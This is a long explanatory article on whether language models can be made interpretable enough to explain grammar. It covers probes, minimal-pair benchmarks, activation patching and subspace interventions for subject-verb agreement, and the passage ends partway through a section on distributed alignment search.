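# Can large language models be made interpretable enough to explain how language works?

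## What a language model contains and what there is to explain

A large language model is a computer program that takes text and assigns a probability to every item that could come next. A chatbot writes by drawing one item according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. The program consists mostly of numbers, billions of them in a large model. An automatic procedure, rather than an engineer, set their values by adjusting them step by step to improve predictions on an enormous collection of text. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's output from the numbers inside it.

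Grammar suits this work because linguists have described it in detail. In "The keys to the cabinet lie there", an English speaker uses "lie", not "lies", because the subject is the plural "keys", even though the singular "cabinet" comes right before the verb. Language models usually favour the correct form too. Nobody wrote the rule into them, so something in their numbers must have the same effect.

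### From words to a probability

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes transformers that generate text as a series of additions to lists of numbers.

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "The keys to the cabinet" probably makes five. It then looks up each token's vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, in a table. GPT2-XL, the largest version of a model that OpenAI released in 2019, uses 1,600 numbers per token, and the biggest models use tens of thousands. At this stage the vector for "cabinet" contains no information about "keys".

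The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 48 of them in GPT2-XL. Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block. The attention block contains several attention heads, and each head combines information from different positions in the text. For the token at position *i*, a head computes

output at *i* = sum over all positions *j* up to *i* of (share of *j*) × (vector at *j*) × (a matrix belonging to that head)

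The shares add up to one. The head computes them by scoring how well the vector at *i* matches each vector at or before that position, using further matrices of its own. The feed-forward block works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

Both blocks add their output to the token's existing vector, so at any depth that vector equals the original vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream.

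Given "The keys to the cabinet", the model predicts the verb from the vector at the last token, "cabinet". Only attention moves information between positions, so attention heads must carry the fact that "keys" is plural to "cabinet", in one step or several. A single head could do this by giving "keys" a large share of its attention and copying the part of the "keys" vector that marks plural. Experiments are needed to determine whether real models do it this way.

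After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector at "cabinet" by one more matrix, which yields a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. If "lie" and "lies" are single tokens, the comparison between them is simple:

log [P(lie) / P(lies)] = score(lie) − score(lies)

The final vector is a sum and the last multiplication is linear, so this difference is also a sum, with one term for every attention head and every feed-forward block (setting aside a rescaling step). A researcher can list how much each part of the model contributed to the preference for "lie" in this one sentence. The list is useful but falls well short of an explanation, because what a late head adds depends on what earlier parts put into the vectors it uses.

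### Weights, activations and training

The numbers in all these matrices are the model's weights. GPT2-XL has about 1.5 billion of them. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed when someone uses the model. An activation is the vector the model computes at one layer for one token of a particular text. For the five tokens of "The keys to the cabinet", GPT2-XL's 48 layers produce 5 × 48 × 1,600 = 384,000 numbers in the residual stream. Changing "keys" to "key" leaves every weight the same but changes the activations at that token and every later token.

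Training begins with random weights. The model predicts the next token in a snippet of text, and the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more likely. For a large model, it repeats this trillions of times. The objective does not refer to subjects, verbs or plurals. Martin Wattenberg of Harvard, speaking in Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, compares the process to growing tomatoes, where the gardener waters and weeds without knowing how the plant works.

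Developers often save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, which researchers can compare to see when an ability appeared. The random seed is the number that determines the random parts of a training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Two runs with different seeds can produce similar abilities but quite different weights, so a finding about one trained network may not apply to others. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, trained their main network 20 times from different random starts and averaged the results. They trained their language model only once because it took longer, and cost still limits this kind of repetition.

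Anyone with the weights can record every number in the model. Trott points out that this doesn't explain the model's behaviour, much as a complete map of the brain's neurons and connections would not explain how a person reads a sentence. Researchers have to run the model on chosen inputs and find out which numbers matter for which outputs.

### Properties spread over many units

The obvious approach is to interpret the numbers in an activation one at a time. Each position is a unit, and one unit might represent "plural". Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, called a scheme with one unit per concept a local representation. They contrasted it with a distributed representation, in which each concept is a pattern over many units and each unit helps represent many concepts.

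A made-up example with four units shows the difficulty. Suppose a model stores four nouns like this:

| Noun | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| keys | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| key | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| cabinets | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| cabinet | −2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

A reading of 0 on unit 1 fits both "key" and "cabinets", which differ in meaning and in number. The other units are ambiguous in the same way, but combinations of units distinguish the words. Adding units 1 and 2 and subtracting units 3 and 4 gives 4 for both plurals and −4 for both singulars. A different combination (unit 1 minus unit 2 plus unit 3 minus unit 4) separates the key words from the cabinet words. Number is thus a direction in the space of all four units, not the value of any one unit. Setting unit 1 to zero for "keys" reduces both sums from 4 to 2, which weakens number and meaning together.

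Distributed codes can help a network generalize. Hinton and his co-authors gave the example of a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions. If the network represents gorillas with a similar pattern, the same change to the weights also raises its estimate that gorillas like onions, without a separate mechanism. Distributed codes can also be compact. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, borrows an example from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe in which four on/off units can label 16 coloured shapes, while a local code would need 16 units. Models may also represent more properties than they have units, which is called superposition and makes the patterns harder to separate.

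In real models, single units do carry some information. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) examined seven models with downloadable weights. For each of 67 grammatical patterns, it identified the 1% of a model's units (768 in GPT2-XL) whose activity differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The sets for different patterns of subject-verb agreement shared about 40% of their units on average, well above the overlap between unrelated patterns. No unit in any model was in all 67 sets, but one in Google's Gemma was in 52, so that unit can hardly represent just one rule.

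### Testing grammar with pairs of sentences

Matching "lie" to "keys" is an example of agreement. Agreement interests linguists because a noun's distance from the verb is a poor guide to whether the verb should agree with it. The rule "agree with the nearest noun" works for "The keys lie there" but fails for "The keys to the cabinet lie there". Linzen and colleagues illustrate this with a similar sentence, "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". They call an intervening noun of the opposite number, like "cabinet", an attractor.

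The experiment by Linzen and colleagues also shows why average accuracy can mislead. They took about 1.35 million sentences from Wikipedia, cut each one off before a present-tense verb, and trained an LSTM (an older type of network that processes words in sequence) to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural. It got 0.83% wrong. A version that received only the common nouns, in order, got 4.2% wrong, because the nouns are enough to predict the verb's number in most sentences. When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, the full network's error rate rose to around 6% and the nouns-only version's rose to 46.4%. An LSTM trained only to predict the next word did worse than chance on the harder sentences, and Linzen and colleagues concluded that next-word prediction was not enough to learn such dependencies. Later models, trained on far more text, have overturned that conclusion,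 though attractors still make them less accurate.

Researchers also heavily test the filler-gap dependency, the link between a moved phrase and the place where the listener interprets it. In "what did she buy __?", "what" is the filler and the gap comes after "buy". The model has to allow for a missing object after "buy" because "what" appeared several tokens earlier.

Researchers usually test both constructions with minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, with one grammatical and the other not. They check which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. Asking a chatbot whether a sentence is grammatical also tests other things, such as whether it can use the word "grammatical". Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* that asking directly underestimates what models have learned.

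Probability differs from grammaticality. GPT-2 assigns a higher probability to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" than to the correct "The moons emerge", because people rarely write about several moons. Hu and her co-authors explain why comparing a correct sentence with an ungrammatical version of it avoids this problem. They treat each sentence as expressing a message *m*, and suppose that a writer makes a grammatical error with small probability ε and that K errors are equally likely. The correct sentence then has a probability of about P(m)(1 − ε), and a version with one particular error has about P(m)(1 − ε)ε/K. Dividing the first by the second cancels P(m) and leaves K/ε, which is large. The two moon sentences express different messages, so the message probabilities don't cancel, and the ungrammatical sentence can be more probable because its message is more common.

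The same reasoning answers a complaint from Leivada and colleagues. They argued that if a model has real grammatical knowledge, a probability threshold should separate good sentences from bad, with no need to compare sentences. Hu and colleagues expect no such threshold, because a rare but correct sentence can easily be less probable than a common one with an error. They tested their account on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese, and the results supported it.

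Comparing two sentences can mislead even when they look well matched. Futrell (2026) reports that GPT-2 gives "The keys to the cabinets are rusty" about 3.25 times the probability of "The key to the cabinets are rusty". Because the subjects differ, the ratio also reflects how often "keys" and "key" follow "The". Comparing the probabilities of "lie" and "lies" after the same words, "The keys to the cabinet", removes that influence.

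The standard collection of pairs is BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, which Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019), in *BLiMP*, generated from templates and a vocabulary of over 3,000 items. It has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs in 12 categories. A model scores a point whenever it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability, so guessing earns 50%. Human raters did the same task. Their majority vote matched the intended answer 96.4% of the time, and individuals matched it 88.6% of the time. These are four of the categories, with GPT-2's scores from the original paper:

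| Category | Acceptable | Unacceptable | GPT-2 | Individual people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject-verb agreement | These casseroles disgust Kayla. | These casseroles disgusts Kayla. | 89.0% | 90.9% |
| Filler-gap | Brett knew what many waiters find. | Brett knew that many waiters find. | 81.3% | 86.9% |
| Island effects (places where a gap may not occur) | Which bikes is John fixing? | Which is John fixing bikes? | 70.6% | 84.9% |
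| Quantifiers | No boy knew fewer than six guys. | No boy knew at most six guys. | 71.3% | 86.6% |

*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises the templates for producing sentences that vary little in structure and often make no sense. The odd content matters less than it might seem, because both sentences in a pair are equally odd. Warstadt and his co-authors themselves raised a more serious worry. On the filler-gap sets, models did well when the bad sentence lacked a gap it needed and failed when it had a gap it should not have had. Someone who looked only at the first kind of pair would have concluded that the models followed a rule, but their behaviour on the second kind contradicts that rule.

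### What 337 studies add up to

In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) systematically review research on transformers' knowledge of syntax. They started with 636 articles, with a cut-off of July 31, 2025, and kept the 337 that tested this knowledge empirically. From these they extracted 3,074 results.

Models do best on the parts of grammar that depend on form. Published scores on BLiMP, a grammar benchmark, average 72% across models of all sizes, and the median is above 85% for every agreement category. The median falls below 75% for several categories that involve both syntax and meaning, including quantifiers and binding (which noun a word like "himself" can refer to). Some models can handle the weak categories, however, and the best model equalled or beat people in seven of 11 categories. Outside the benchmarks, 1,557 accuracy scores from 113 languages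 show a similar but noisier pattern. Accuracy also rises by about 7 percentage points with each step up a scale of digital support for a language.

Most studies that looked inside the models also report positive results. Of 147 studies that used probes (small separate models trained to read a property from activations), 85% recovered syntactic information. Of 140 papers that examined internal mechanisms, 79% found clear evidence of syntactic knowledge. Both figures may be too high, because positive findings are easier to publish. Probes also succeeded about equally often on every kind of grammar, which is a little suspicious because the models' behaviour varied so much between kinds.

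The articles mostly cover English and one family of models. English is the only language in 69% of them and appears in 91%. Google's BERT, from 2018, accounts for 30% of the results, and BERT and its variants together account for 58%. BERT fills in blanks using the words on both sides, so much of what researchers have learned about grammar in transformers concerns a different kind of model from the ones that write text.

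Only 19% of the studies used interventions, in which researchers change something inside the model and see whether its output changes. The rest only observed the model, which makes this the most telling count for anyone who wants an explanation. Graichen and colleagues could not combine the findings on mechanisms into a common account, because the papers applied more than 80 distinct methods to so many different phenomena. Researchers have documented well that models handle a great deal of grammar, but not how they do it.

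### Explaining the model and explaining the language

Tracing every step from "The keys to the cabinet" to "lie" in one model would explain a piece of software. Most linguists who ask how language works want to know about people: what English speakers have in their heads that makes them say "lie", and how children acquire it.

The two questions can have entirely different answers, because a person and a model may choose the same verb by different means. Even shared mistakes don't show that the means are the same. Speakers are prone to errors such as "the key to the cabinets are rusty", as Arehalli and Linzen (2024) note, and attractors, nouns like "cabinets" in that sentence, cause errors in language models too. The resemblance is a reason to look for a common cause, but two quite different processes could both be sensitive to a nearby noun.

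Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, propose a way to use language models to study the brain that does not depend on the two being alike. They treat language models as model systems, somewhat as biologists treat fruit flies. A model shows one way a learner could acquire and store grammatical structure, which gives researchers hypotheses about the brain to test on people. They do not think models replace linguistic theory, and they argue that describing what a model has learned about language requires the theory's concepts. Some linguists reject even this limited proposal. It also requires explaining the model first, because researchers cannot derive hypotheses about the brain from a mechanism they cannot describe.

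## Reading grammar out of activations with probes

Researchers have trained probes to read many properties from a language model's activations, ranging from a noun's number to a sentence's whole parse tree. *Schrödinger's tree* distinguishes probes, which test what a model's activations represent, from minimal pairs, which test its behaviour.

### Linear probes

To build a probe for grammatical number, a researcher runs a language model on many sentences and records the activation for each noun at one layer. The researcher labels each noun singular or plural and trains the probe to predict the label from the activation, while the language model's weights stay fixed. The researcher then tests the probe on sentences that were not used in training.

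A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the units in the activation:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Here the h's are the units, and training sets the w's and b. A positive score means plural and a negative score means singular. In the made-up example with four units, the sum that separated plurals from singulars was a linear probe with weights 1, 1, −1 and −1. A linear probe suits distributed representations because it can combine units in this way.

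Researchers keep probes small because a large one could work out the grammar by itself. According to *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021), a syntactic probe differs from an ordinary parser mainly in its purpose. A parser should find the right tree by any means, while a probe should only reveal what the activations already contain.

### Trees as distances

Number is a property of a single word, but choosing "lie" over "lies" also requires knowing which noun is the subject. Linguists can show this with a dependency tree, in which every word except the main verb hangs from another word. In "The keys to the cabinet lie there", "keys" and "there" hang from "lie", "The" and "to" hang from "keys", "cabinet" hangs from "to", and the second "the" hangs from "cabinet". The distance between two words in the tree is the number of links on the path between them.

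| Pair of words | Steps in the string | Steps in the tree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| keys, lie | 4 | 1 |
| cabinet, lie | 1 | 3 |
| keys, cabinet | 3 | 2 |
| lie, there | 1 | 1 |

In "the keys to the cabinet are", "cabinet" is the closest noun to the verb in the string, but in the syntax tree it is three steps away and "keys" is adjacent. If a model's activations contained these tree distances, "agree with the nearest noun" would be a good rule, because the nearest noun in the tree is "keys".

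Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for these distances in BERT and in ELMo, an LSTM-based model from 2018. Their structural probe is a matrix B, which predicts the tree distance between words i and j from their activations:

predicted distance = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

The probe subtracts one activation from the other, multiplies the difference by B, squares each number in the result and adds the squares to get a predicted distance. Multiplying by B can shrink the directions unrelated to syntax and stretch the ones that are related. Training adjusts B to make the predictions match the true distances between all pairs of words within each sentence, using a large set of newspaper sentences that linguists had parsed by hand. The same B has to work for every sentence.

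Squaring the distances lets a tree fit exactly into ordinary space. If "lie" is at the origin and every link has its own axis, "keys" is at (1, 0, 0), "to" at (1, 1, 0) and "cabinet" at (1, 1, 1). The squared distance from "lie" is 1 for "keys" and 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 for "cabinet", just as in the tree. The unsquared distance to "cabinet" is about 1.73. Hewitt and Manning, however, used squares because they worked better in practice.

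An algorithm turns the predicted distances into a tree by picking the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. The score, called UUAS (undirected unlabelled attachment score), is the percentage of the true links that this tree contains. The seven words of the example have six links.

The best layer of BERT-large scored 82.5% and ELMo scored 77.0%, compared with 48.9% for linking each word to the next one. A network with ELMo's design but an untrained layer of random weights scored 59.8%, so what the models learned in training accounts for a good part of the result. The syntax was also compact, since letting B keep more than 64 or 128 dimensions, out of up to 1,024, brought no further gain. A companion probe for each word's depth in the tree identified the sentence's root about 90% of the time.

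Hewitt and Manning took this as evidence that entire parse trees are implicit in the geometry of the activations. But a probe can have a high average score and still miss an important link. If it joined "lie" to "cabinet" instead of "keys" and got every other link right, it would score five out of six, or 83%, despite missing the one link that determines whether the verb is singular or plural.

In *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a plain-language companion to the paper, Hewitt tried four sentences with more and more plural nouns between a singular subject and its verb. The subject and verb stayed close together in the probe's space, though the trees had other mistakes. Results were worse in a much larger test by Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025). For *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, they generated 80,000 sentences and applied probes to BERT and two newer models,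 Mistral and Llama 2. The probe's accuracy fell by about 40 percentage points when the subject and verb were just three words apart. In sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are big", the probe tended to link both nouns to the verb.

Diego-Simón and colleagues also found that the probe did worse when the two nouns were both singular or both plural. The predictability of the words made little difference, so the probe was not just picking up common phrases. They suggest that the bias towards nearby words could come from the probe, because most links in its training sentences join neighbouring words, or from the language models. Even so, the probes recovered syntactic links much better than the baselines did.

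Newer models score lower than BERT. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) reports 56% to 67% for 13 models, with the best results in the middle layers. These figures are not directly comparable with BERT's because the paper used different sentences and a different convention for drawing trees. There is also reason to expect a gap, because a model that writes text computes its activation for "keys" before it reaches "lie", while BERT has access to both words at once.

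### Did the probe learn the task itself?

A model's activations usually contain enough information to identify the words in a sentence. Given enough training data, a powerful probe could learn English grammar from the labels and apply it to those words. The probe could therefore be highly accurate even if the language model did not represent grammar.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring how much a probe can learn by itself. They started with part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe assigns each word one of 45 tags, such as plural noun. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so "keys" might get tag 12 wherever it appears and "cabinet" tag 31. Nothing in English would lead a language model to learn these tags, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. They defined a probe's selectivity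 as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the larger neural network are about equally accurate on the real tags. But the network is nearly as good at learning nonsense tags, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real ones is weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting the network to 10 hidden units barely lowered that accuracy but made it much worse at learning nonsense tags.

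Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's second layer scored slightly lower than its first on real tags (96.6%) but had higher selectivity (31.4). An untrained network scored almost as well as the second layer on real tags (96.3%), but its selectivity was only 20.6, so the similar scores are not good evidence that the second layer had learned next to nothing about parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the untrained network relied more on recognising individual words.

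The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still presents control tasks as a baseline for probes, but a high control score can reflect the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that recasts the probing question as a prompt for the language model, and the method scored 74.5% on random tags. If that success came entirely from the probe, as is usually assumed, the method would be the least selective in the comparison, which contradicts the paper's other evidence. However, the random tags depend on which word it is, and a probe can identify the word more easily from some activations than from others.

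Even a perfectly selective probe can't show whether a model uses the information the probe finds. The activation at "cabinet" might contain the information that "keys" is plural without any later layer using it to choose "lie". Hewitt makes a related point in his companion piece, that a probe can only establish whether a model encodes something in a form the probe can extract. The success that Graichen and colleagues found across 147 probing studies therefore provides little evidence about how models produce grammatical text. To show that a model uses the information, researchers have to change it and observe the output.

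### Probe scores and grammatical performance

If the trees that probes find affect a model's grammar, one might expect models with better trees to make fewer grammatical errors. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this on 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Twenty-one write text, and the rest are BERT-like models and models that turn one text into another.

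They trained three syntax probes on each model. The first was Hewitt and Manning's structural probe. The second replaced that probe's matrix B with a rotation followed by a rescaling of each axis. The third predicted which word each word depends on, so it had to get the direction of every link right. They then applied the probes to the acceptable sentences in BLiMP, the benchmark of minimal pairs, and compared each model's tree scores with its accuracy on the pairs.

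A correlation could arise even if syntax played no part, because a better model may have richer activations, which would help on both measures. Agarwal and colleagues therefore added a control probe that predicted the distance between two words in GloVe, an older system that gives each word one vector regardless of context. They compared only words with the same part of speech, to keep syntax out of the task as far as possible.

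They then fitted a straight line across the 32 models:

BLiMP accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × (probe score) + error

| Syntax probe | Slope β₁ | p-value | Adjusted R² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Rotation and rescaling | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Direction of links | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |

A slope of 0.133 means that a model whose trees are 10 points better would score about 1.3 points higher on BLiMP. None of the slopes is statistically significant, and probe scores account for at most 5% of the variation between models (the R² column). Adding the control probe to the equation reduced the structural probe's slope to 0.109.

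Separate regressions for 13 kinds of grammar did no better. For subject-verb agreement and filler-gap dependencies, where a parse tree ought to help most, the slopes were slightly negative and far from significant. The exception was anaphor agreement, the choice between words like "himself" and "themselves", where two of the syntax probes significantly predicted accuracy. But the control probe, which was not supposed to capture syntax, also significantly predicted accuracy on irregular verb forms. With so many comparisons, the anaphor result could easily be due to chance.

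An overall tree score might be too crude, since only one link decides the verb in "The keys to the cabinet lie there". Agarwal and colleagues took four of the hardest sets of pairs and checked only the link that decides the verb. For "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", they asked whether the probe linked "prints" to "aggravate" and whether the model preferred "aggravate" to "aggravates". In three of the four sets, the two results matched (both right or both wrong) only 40% to 60% of the time for most models. Two unrelated tests would match half the time if either one was right half the time. Tree scores for whole sentences were hardly more informative. Only 8 of BLiMP's 67 sets had at least five models whose trees were significantly better for the pairs they got right.

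These results show that a model's probe accuracy is not a good guide to its grammatical performance. Ranking models by their tree scores would not reliably predict their ranking on BLiMP. There may still be a weak relationship. The estimated slope across 32 models was 0.133 (p = 0.117), so the true slope could plausibly be anything from just below zero to about 0.3.

These results don't refute the claim that models encode syntax, or even that they use it. All 32 models might have trees that are good enough for agreement and differ on BLiMP for other reasons, such as how well they handle rare words. The regression line would then be flat even though every model relied on its trees. Models could also store syntax in a form that these probes miss. *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) reports that a non-linear probe recovered trees better than the linear one in all six languages tested. Agarwal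 and colleagues studied only English. They also did not alter any activations, so their experiment could not show whether a model used a particular link.

### Grammaticality apart from probability

Besides syntax trees, researchers can probe for whether the sentence so far is grammatical, which a model might represent separately from how probable the sentence is. Some linguists deny that language models can make this distinction, since the models are trained only to predict likely text.

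In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to detect grammaticality in six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and damaged a copy of each by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring words. For example, "They had to do it" became "They had to Krenz do it". The probe received the activation at the last token, usually a full stop, and learned to tell originals from damaged copies. They also had another language model check a sample, and it judged about 94% of the damaged sentences unacceptable.

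They then tested the probe on sentences that linguists had designed, whose errors are far subtler than shuffled words. For comparison, they also scored each sentence by the model's average log probability per token. Besides accuracy on minimal pairs, they report AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

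| Test | Sentence probability | Probe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BLiMP, minimal pairs (accuracy) | 75–80% | 80–88% |
| BLiMP, unmatched sentences (AUC) | 0.58–0.62 | 0.71–0.79 |
| CoLA, single sentences with acceptability labels (AUC) | 0.62–0.70 | 0.74–0.82 |
| SyntaxGym, grammatical test suites (AUC) | 0.49–0.56 | 0.55–0.71 |

The ranges cover all six models and their 95% confidence intervals. The probe helped most with unmatched sentences, where differences in meaning distort probability. It also did well on agreement, raising accuracy on subject-verb pairs from 83% to 97% for the smaller Gemma model. But for ellipsis (leaving out words that the context supplies), probability was more accurate in every model.

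Several other results suggest that the probe measures something other than probability. On pairs such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle", where both sentences are grammatical but one is more plausible, the probe was worse than probability at picking the more plausible sentence. On BLiMP, its scores correlated only weakly with probability, at 0.23 to 0.31. Although trained only on English, the probe also worked to some extent in other languages. With the larger Gemma model, it reached an AUC of 0.83 on Swedish, compared with 0.66 for probability.

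This doesn't mean that grammaticality is represented separately, because Wang and colleagues could also predict sentence probability fairly well from the same activations, with an R² of 0.51 to 0.68 at the last token. A probe restricted to about ten well-chosen units still worked, and probes on small random sets of units also worked, but less well. The information is widely distributed, though some units carry more of it than others.

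Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, tested more directly whether a probe can detect grammaticality rather than probability, using 25 models. Their probe was simply the average activation for grammatical sentences minus the average for ungrammatical ones. To break the link with probability, they built it from unusually improbable grammatical sentences and unusually probable ungrammatical ones. A probe that detected probability should then have failed or given reversed answers, but accuracy fell by at most 3.19 percentage points.

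Their probes could also detect an error as soon as it occurred. In "These dogs likes to jump", the signal appears at "likes", not "dogs". Model size made a large difference. A probe built on examples from linguistics papers and a textbook worked on 13% of BLiMP's sets in the smallest model and 94% in Qwen3-14B, which is about a thousand times larger. However, about 11% of the grammaticality probes also picked up aspects of meaning, such as plausibility or truth. Li and Kim conclude from this that the direction mixes grammaticality with general acceptability but mostly reflects grammaticality.

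Together, the two studies provide good evidence that activations contain information about grammaticality that the probability of the whole sentence does not capture. They don't rule out the simpler explanation that the models keep a trace of any very unexpected word. One wrong verb hardly changes the average probability of a long sentence, but the verb itself may be very improbable, and leave a trace that a probe can detect at the full stop. Both studies compared their probes with the probability of whole sentences, which would not reveal a single improbable word.

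Timing also matters for "The keys to the cabinet lie there". The model has to favour "lie" over "lies" at "cabinet", before either form has appeared, but these probes detect an error at the wrong verb or after it. The error signal they detect therefore cannot be what made the model prefer "lie".

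## Changing activations to test what the model uses

While the model processes a sentence, researchers replace an activation, usually with one from the same model's run on a similar sentence. Using arbitrary numbers would be simpler, but it could ruin the output for reasons unrelated to grammar.

### Copying an activation from one run to another

Researchers call this activation patching, or an interchange intervention. For the running example, it has four steps:

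1. Run the model on "The keys to the cabinet" and save every activation.
2. Run it on "The key to the cabinet" and record log p(lie) − log p(lies).
3. Run the singular version again, but at one layer and one token, replace the activation with the saved one from the same place in the plural run. Let the remaining layers compute as usual.
4. Record the difference again, and repeat for other layers and tokens.

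The two versions need the same number of tokens, so that every activation has a counterpart. They should also differ only in the property under test, because patching only shows the effects of what differs between the runs.

Suppose the difference is 3 in the plural run and −2 in the singular run. "Lie" is then about 20 times as probable as "lies" in the first run, and "lies" about seven times as probable as "lie" in the second. A common measure of a patch's effect is the share of this gap that it closes:

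recovery = (patched − singular) / (plural − singular)

With made-up numbers, the results might look like this:

| Activation copied from the plural run | log p(lie) − log p(lies) | Recovery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | −2.0 | 0% |
| Noun ("keys"), layer 2 | 2.5 | 90% |
| "cabinet", layer 2 | −2.0 | 0% |
| Output of one attention head at "cabinet", layer 13 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Noun ("keys"), layer 20 | −1.5 | 10% |
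| "cabinet", layer 20 | 2.5 | 90% |

In this imaginary model, the information that decides the verb is at the noun in the early layers and at "cabinet" in the later ones. One attention head between those layers accounts for about half of the effect. The percentages recovered by patching different heads need not add up to 100%, because later layers respond non-linearly and several heads may carry the same information. Patching "cabinet" after the last layer would always recover 100%, because the model computes its prediction from that vector alone.

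Researchers can also copy activations from the singular run into the plural one, and the two directions can give different results. Suppose either of two heads can trigger a plural verb by itself. Copying one head's plural output into the singular run then switches the verb to "lie". Copying the same head's singular output into the plural run leaves the verb unchanged, because the other head still triggers "lie".

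### A number signal shared by English and Spanish

*On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024) applied activation patching to Gemma 2B, a small Google model. Its English sentences had a relative clause between the subject and the verb. In one pair, the subject was "executive" or "executives", and the model had to choose between "has" and "have".

Patching the subject noun in the early layers had a large effect on the verb. The information reached the last token at layer 13, where head 7 had the largest effect of any attention head in the model. A head in layer 17 also helped, while another head in that layer worked against the correct verb form.

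What head 7 added to the last token's vector varied most along a direction that separated sentences with singular subjects from those with plural subjects. One unit in the same layer's feed-forward block responded to this difference. Its value was positive for plural subjects, which raised the scores of "are" and "were", and negative for singular subjects, which raised the scores of "is" and "has". However, negative values also raised the scores of a few plural verbs in other languages, such as the Spanish "continúan".

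Head 7 spread its attention broadly over the sentence instead of giving most of it to the subject. Patching also showed that the two words after the subject, "that" and the next verb, received information from the subject in the middle layers, so the head may have picked up the subject's grammatical number from those words.

Spanish sentences gave nearly the same results, and the same head ranked highest. To test whether the two languages shared the signal, Ferrando and Costa-jussà added the direction found in English to head 7's output in Spanish sentences with singular subjects. Gemma then gave plural verbs a higher probability than singular ones. Subtracting the direction in sentences with plural subjects had the opposite effect. Gemma's other top predictions mostly stayed the same, which suggests that the direction affects number and little else.

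Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B each had a head with a similar role, but in Gemma 2 2B the English direction fully reversed the Spanish preference only for plural subjects. All these models come from one company, and English and Spanish are related languages.

In a later and much broader study, *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) patched individual attention heads in models from five families, using 29 languages. Their prompts named a verb and a pronoun and asked for the present-tense form. For each language, they mapped how much each head mattered, then correlated the maps of different languages within the same model. They did not compare head positions across models. Heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily, as Trott points out in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025), so head 7 in layer 13 of Gemma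 2B need not correspond to the head with the same number in another model.

The maps were similar for the 24 languages whose verbs change with the subject, and much less similar between those languages and the four whose verbs do not. English was closer to the first group when the subject was third person singular, the one case in which most English verbs change in the present tense. The similarity therefore seems to depend on whether the language requires agreement in that context. However, the prompts resembled grammar exercises and had no noun like "cabinet" between the subject and the verb, so they provide little evidence about how a model handles agreement across such a noun.

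### Swapping part of an activation

Copying a whole activation replaces everything in it. Little besides number differs between "keys" and "key", but copying the activation for "cabinets" into the place of "key" would change the noun's meaning too. Distributed alignment search, or DAS, looks for a subspace (a small set of directions) that contains the property of interest, and swaps only that part:

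h′ = h_base + Rᵀ(R h_source − R h_base)

h_base is the activation to change, and h_source supplies the new value. The rows of the matrix R are directions of length one, at right angles to each other. Multiplying an activation by R gives its coordinate along each direction, so the bracket is the required change in coordinates. Rᵀ turns that change back into a full-length vector. The part of h_base at right angles to these directions does not change.

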